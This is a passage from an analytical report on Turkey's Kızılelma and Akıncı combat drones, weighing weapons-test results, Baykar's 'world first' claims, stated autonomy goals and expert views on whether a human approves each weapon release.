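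Later that month Kızılelma released two kinds of guided munition, TEBER-82 and TOLUN, from its internal weapons bay and hit its targets, according to Yeni Akit's *Dahili yuvadan İlk atış testlerini başarıyla tamamladı Kızılelma sektirmiyor* (2026). Carrying weapons internally instead of under the wings helps the aircraft survive by making it harder to see on radar, but it doesn't affect who decides to release them.

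In February 2026, Akıncı shot down an aerial target with Eren, a small jet-powered munition from the Turkish company Roketsan that can fly for 15 minutes and up to 100 km. Eren has an infrared camera in its nose that enables it to identify and engage targets autonomously, according to Binnie (2026), in *Akinci UAV shoots down aerial target with Eren missile*. If it works as described, an operator could send Eren towards an area and let it choose a target there, even though Akıncı itself would be no more autonomous than before. Baykar's video shows a launch and a hit, but not whether an operator had already picked out the target. If one had, Eren behaved much like any other homing missile.

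### How well the "world first" claims hold up

After the Sinop shot, Baykar wrongly claimed that Kızılelma was the only drone that had proved it could fight other aircraft and the first to fire at an aerial target. An American Predator drone fired a Stinger missile at an Iraqi fighter in 2002, though the fighter shot the Predator down. In a 2017 test, as TWZ noted, a propeller-driven American MQ-9 Reaper shot down a target drone with a Sidewinder missile.

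In the same release, Baykar made a narrower claim that is much easier to defend, that Kızılelma was the first uncrewed fighter jet to destroy a jet-powered target with a beyond-visual-range missile. The American drones used short-range heat-seeking missiles. A radar-guided shot is technically harder because the aircraft generally has to track a distant target and send the missile updates. No earlier example is publicly known. *Turkish Kizilelma Fighter Drone Declared Operational* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the American YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built by Anduril, did not fire a comparable missile at a target until July 2026. By that month Baykar was using the narrower wording.

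Akıncı's air-to-air interception with an Eren came nearly three months after Kızılelma's and more than eight years after the Reaper's, although Roketsan declared it the first by an armed drone.

Baykar's claim to the first autonomous close formation of two uncrewed fighters is plausible. The Aviationist reported in November 2025 that the two new American designs had only flown alone. But very few uncrewed fighters existed at the time, so being first is a modest distinction. None of these records measures autonomy, because a drone could set every one of them with a person approving each shot.

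### How far to trust the results

Almost everything known about these tests comes from the companies that ran them. Baykar chose what to film and release, and Selçuk Bayraktar led the JET-230 firing. The Turkish air force took part in the Sinop test and its commander praised the result, which makes it very unlikely that the hit was invented. But the air force is also the customer, and it has not published its own evaluation.

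The tests were also scripted, which is normal and prudent for a new aircraft. The software therefore met situations its developers had prepared it for. Baykar does not report that the target at Sinop tried to dodge, jam the radar or shoot back. The tests also did not include a sky crowded with airliners, or an enemy trying to disguise one kind of aircraft as another. People would most want to know what the aircraft does by itself in those conditions, where its mistakes would do the most harm.

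Before the first Kızılelma deliveries, Army Recognition reported plans for pilots to train for five months and complete 30 successful sorties before qualifying. Baykar evidently expects pilots to do a lot, which suggests limits to the aircraft's autonomy, although the course length doesn't show how much of the training covers flying and how much covers weapons.

The biggest gap in the public evidence is data on failures. Baykar announces hits but has published no count of missed shots, abandoned launches, lost links or times someone on the ground had to take over. The Sinop test was one live shot at one aerial target, so a system that worked only half the time would have had an even chance of passing it.

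## Stated goals and how analysts read them

The tests don't show who gives permission to fire, so the best remaining evidence is what the makers and the Turkish government say they intend, and how outside analysts interpret those statements.

### What the makers want

Baykar wants Kızılelma to be able to fight without a piloted aircraft beside it. In the Atlantic Council's *Q&A with Haluk Bayraktar*, apparently from 2025, Baykar's chief executive said "We do not envision it as a loyal wingman", meaning a drone that accompanies and supports a piloted fighter. He pictured it operating on its own with a "fleet control system" and few operators. He also expects uncrewed aircraft to eventually replace all the world's roughly 13,000 piloted fighters, with perhaps three to five for each one, though he conceded that nobody can prove this yet. His brother Selçuk, in remarks carried by the Turkish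 aviation site haber.aero, said people now see the current fifth generation of fighters as the last with pilots.

In Ukrinform's *Our relationship with Ukraine goes well beyond a simple trade agreement* (2025), Haluk Bayraktar expects networked swarms to matter more than individual aircraft within ten years, with Baykar designing the AI that acts as their "brain". He thinks that within 20 years machines could become teammates that think and debate with people. He didn't mention who would control the weapons, but in the Atlantic Council interview he said Kızılelma will use AI to help with "delegation of command", which could mean anything from dividing up patrol routes to handing over the decision to fire.

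Baykar stated its most specific goal in its release on the two-jet formation flight, where it wrote that patrol and interception missions "will be performed autonomously by KIZILELMA fleets". It gave no date and did not mention firing weapons.

Baykar and Leonardo were more cautious in their joint release on the K-SWARM trials, reproduced in EDR Magazine's *Leonardo and Baykar set major milestone*. They expect better AI to move uncrewed aircraft gradually from remote piloting to autonomy "while maintaining full control and decision-making". They don't say who keeps that control, but they presumably mean the pilots, since the same sentence is about reducing pilots' workload.

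The two goals are compatible if a person still approves any shot, even if software does all the flying. Most peacetime interceptions end without a shot. A fighter flies out, gets close enough to identify the intruder and escorts it away. The goals conflict if "interception" includes shooting down an aircraft that no person has approved as a target, and Baykar hasn't explained whether it does.

"Full control" can also describe very different levels of human involvement. In the May trials, the M-346 crew had full control when they picked a formation on a screen and Kızılelma's software flew the aircraft. By that standard, a commander who told a fleet to attack anything entering a certain area might also claim full control, even though nobody would approve individual targets.

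### What the government says about human control

Baykar does not appear to have said publicly who must approve a weapon's release from either aircraft. In a statement to the UN's disarmament committee, Türkiye (2025) promised that "meaningful human control", ethical safeguards and international law would guide its development of AI, including for military use. It did not define "meaningful human control" or apply it to any particular weapon.

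People disagree about what "meaningful human control" requires. Sözübir traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British policy by a non-governmental organisation, and describes two schools. Minimalists would allow any autonomous weapon that can comply with the laws of war, whether a person presses the button for each attack or switches on a weapon that then picks its own targets. Maximalists would ban autonomous weapons altogether. Sözübir places Türkiye closer to the minimalists and finds this unsurprising for a major drone producer, but he cites no official statement.

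The later UN statement doesn't prove him wrong, since a minimalist could agree with all of it. The statement is also hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the former SSB head's 2021 remark that Turkish drones would soon fire on their own. SSB itself does not seem to have published a policy that would settle the matter.

### Pairing Kızılelma with KAAN

KAAN is a piloted stealth fighter that Turkish Aerospace is developing with government money. TWZ described Kızılelma as a prospective companion for it, but found it unclear how the two would work together. SSB's head, Haluk Görgün, discussed the subject in a June 2026 interview. Yeni Akit's *Türkiye’den göklerde ezber bozacak harekat konsepti* (2026) carried the interview under a headline that said KAAN, Kızılelma and Anka-3 would join forces.

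Haluk Bayraktar has been less enthusiastic, saying that Kızılelma could work with piloted fighters "in theory". His caution makes commercial sense, because Baykar builds no piloted aircraft, while Turkish Aerospace can sell its own jet drone, the Anka-3, alongside its KAAN fighter. At a trade show in 2026, Turkish Aerospace presented a formation of one KAAN and two Anka-3s in which the piloted aircraft supervises targeting and engagement, according to Army Recognition's *Türkiye unveils autonomous wingman concept linking Kaan fighter with Anka III drones* (2026). "Supervises" could mean that the pilot approves each shot or only that the pilot can stop one.

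The air force may not share Baykar's preference. The Daily Sabah commentary *Kızılelma positions Türkiye to redefine the future of unmanned air combat* predicts that the air force will use Kızılelma mainly alongside piloted jets. It argues that the drone can fly alone, in a swarm or as a wingman, depending on the user's doctrine.

The choice affects how easily a person can approve a shot. A pilot flying nearby can do it over a short radio link, which is relatively hard to jam. The curve of the Earth blocks a ground station's direct link to an aircraft at 25,000 feet beyond roughly 370 km, which is well inside Kızılelma's combat radius. Beyond that distance, a jet flying alone needs a satellite or another relay, or approval given in advance.

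When drones fly with a piloted fighter, the pilot's attention limits how closely they can be supervised. The Aviationist linked the K-SWARM work to the fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing, with as many as six drones currently envisioned per piloted aircraft. A pilot in combat would struggle to examine every target that six drones proposed.

### Who approved the Sinop shot

*Not today, but soon* (2026), a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, gives the most direct outside judgement. It considers it "most unlikely" that Kızılelma fired without human permission, because this was a first test and Baykar and the air force would almost certainly have wanted tight control. This inference rests on how people run tests rather than on evidence from the flight, but it is strong because an unapproved launch would have endangered the piloted F-16s nearby.

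The Strategist also says that someone aboard one of those F-16s probably authorised the shot, which is less convincing. TWZ left open whether the drone was controlled from the F-16s, the ground or both, and noted that control from a piloted fighter would be a very significant achievement, so far confined to American and probably Chinese experiments. Baykar readily announces firsts, but it didn't announce that one. When the M-346 crew took control of a Kızılelma six months later, they needed new cockpit equipment, and both companies publicised the result. The final command at Sinop more likely came from the ground control station, though an officer in an F-16 could have given permission by voice.

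Boeing was much more open about a similar test, soon afterwards, of its MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet developed in Australia. According to Boeing, as reported in The Strategist, the crew of a piloted Super Hornet fighter detected, identified and tracked a target drone, and passed the data to the MQ-28 and to a Wedgetail, a piloted radar aircraft. An operator on the Wedgetail was in charge of the MQ-28, which manoeuvred into position and, once the operator gave permission, fired a missile that hit the drone.

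According to Baykar, Kızılelma did more of the sensing than the MQ-28 because it used its own radar, while the MQ-28 relied on another aircraft. Nothing published shows that Kızılelma had more freedom to fire. The MQ-28 test shows that a company can disclose who gave permission to fire without revealing much about how its aircraft works.

The Strategist is on weaker ground about Baykar's plans. It takes the goal of autonomous interception to include launching missiles, and suggests that the "designated airspace" in Baykar's release might mean zones where anything in the air is a permitted target. In the release, that phrase describes the airspace that piloted fighters secure today, and the sentence doesn't mention missiles. (The commentary also states that no uncrewed aircraft was known to have fired an air-to-air missile before Kızılelma, overlooking the Predator in 2002.)

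The Strategist predicts that fully autonomous air combat will eventually arrive. It says European countries will probably require human permission to shoot, while some other countries will be less strict and may find Kızılelma attractive. This is plausible, but the commentary names no such buyer, and Baykar does not advertise a mode that fires without human approval. Haluk Bayraktar told the Atlantic Council that every export also needs a licence from the Turkish defence ministry, which consults the foreign ministry and the intelligence services. The government could refuse to export such a mode, or it could leave the rules of engagement to the buyer.

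### A new class of aircraft

Turkish commentators have written more about what kind of aircraft Kızılelma is than about who fires its weapons. The Daily Sabah commentary places Kızılelma in a different category from foreign wingman drones because it combines a fighter's radar, an infrared targeting system, internal weapons bays and an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust for more thrust. The commentary infers from this equipment and the planned AI-supported flight computers that the jet will be able to intercept, evade and dogfight. The equipment exists, but no published test has shown the jet dogfighting.

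*Türkiye’s Kizilelma just changed airpower forever*, an opinion piece from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World, concludes from the Sinop shot that uncrewed aircraft have moved from supporting roles to front-line combat. One shot at a cooperative target isn't enough evidence for that conclusion. The piece also argues that a government that doesn't risk losing a pilot may send drones to confront hostile aircraft "early and often", which could strengthen deterrence. Sözübir starts from the same premise but warns that leaders who no longer fear casualties may find it easier to start wars. Either effect could occur even if a person approved every shot.

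Newdick, writing on 24 November 2026, also considers Kızılelma unusual but is more cautious about what it can do. He places it between a traditional strike drone and a collaborative combat aircraft, the American term for an uncrewed jet that fights alongside piloted fighters. The two American designs, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, are built entirely for such teams, whereas Kızılelma is an independent fighter that may also join one. The American programme is not far behind, as both designs won production contracts in June 2026 and an experimental unit received its first aircraft in September.

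Newdick reviewed the missile shot and the formation flights and judged it still "unclear" how far Kızılelma can detect, identify, track and engage hostile aircraft independently. This was five days after the first deliveries, when the drone had already entered service.

### Does autonomous flight lead to autonomous firing?

The Strategist treats the two-jet formation flight as a step towards missions in which Kızılelma decides for itself when to launch. This reading has some merit, because an aircraft that needs a person to steer it can't fight alone. Baykar said nobody intervened in the formation-flying part of the test, according to Turkish Minute (2025). But keeping formation is a problem of measurement and control, and getting better at it doesn't help software judge whether an aircraft is a lawful target.

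Autonomous flight is more likely to lead to autonomous firing indirectly, by letting a few operators manage a whole fleet. Their approval then becomes the slowest part of an attack, and commanders have a reason to relax the requirement for it. Sözübir described this pressure in 2021, writing that the demand for speed and precision was exposing human supervision as a limit on what machines could do.

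A common answer is to have a person supervise the system instead of approving each step. Akıllı, a Turkish professor of international relations, makes this case for the American YFQ-44A in *Next in aerial autonomous weapons* (2025). He argues that software can respond to threats in milliseconds while an operator "on the loop" remains responsible and can override a mistake. But if the software acts that quickly, the operator will often learn of a mistake only after the missile has been fired. Sözübir raised the same objection about machine speed in general.

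Baykar is also working on target-recognition software, which is closer to the decision to fire than formation flying is. *What Kind of Weapon System Is the Baykar Kemankes?*, by Kasapoglu, a fellow at the Hudson Institute in Washington, examines a small cruise missile that the company introduced in 2023. Kemankeş has a range of about 200 km, can stay in the air for an hour and uses machine learning to evaluate targets through its camera. Kasapoglu wrote that the first versions would not find and attack targets with humans out of the loop, but he had "no doubt" that autonomy levels would be very different by the 2030s and 2040s. This later autonomy is his forecast, not a feature of the current product. The article is also about a missile, so it isn't evidence that Kızılelma recognises targets in the same way.

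Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis, interviewed in March 2026 for Rudaw's *AI still not making kill decisions in drone warfare*, said no country had publicly demonstrated fully autonomous lethal decisions. He said humans remained "in or on the loop", but that description would also fit an aircraft that fires unless someone stops it.

### Jamming and an enemy that fights back

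Analysts also differ on whether the aircraft would cope in a real air battle. Optimists point mainly to its design. *A World First*, published by Quwa, a defence publication with a focus on Pakistan, argues that Turkish companies are developing the airframe, sensors, data links and autonomy together, and that the new links resist jamming and have little delay. Quwa infers much of this from the companies' range of products, not from tests under jamming.

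Jamming could disrupt either the link to the operator or the aircraft's radar. Kızılelma's infrared sensor partly compensates for radar jamming, since it emits nothing and radio interference can't blind it, but it is worse than radar at measuring distance. A broken link is harder to deal with, because an aircraft that needs a person's approval for each shot can't fire without it. Sözübir reported that Baykar's website proposed more onboard AI as a remedy for delay and lost links, and he expected Akıncı to be autonomous in "specific combat situations". He didn't establish whether that would include firing.

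Delay matters less at long range than he feared. If Kızılelma locked on to an approaching jet at 48 km, as it did with the F-16 in the rehearsal, and both flew at Mach 0.9, they would take nearly a minute and a half to meet. A satellite link might add half a second to the exchange with the operator, and the jets would close by less than 300 metres in that time. An enemy missile would shorten the time available, but a person could still approve a shot. In a close turning fight, however, half a second could decide who gets to fire.

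A manoeuvring enemy would also test how well the software makes decisions. Sözübir expected machines to beat people at clearly defined tasks but do worse when something unexpected happens, and The Strategist warned that success in a controlled test hardly proves combat effectiveness. The Daily Sabah commentary mentions that Kızılelma could play the enemy in air-combat training, which would pit it against pilots who are trying to win.
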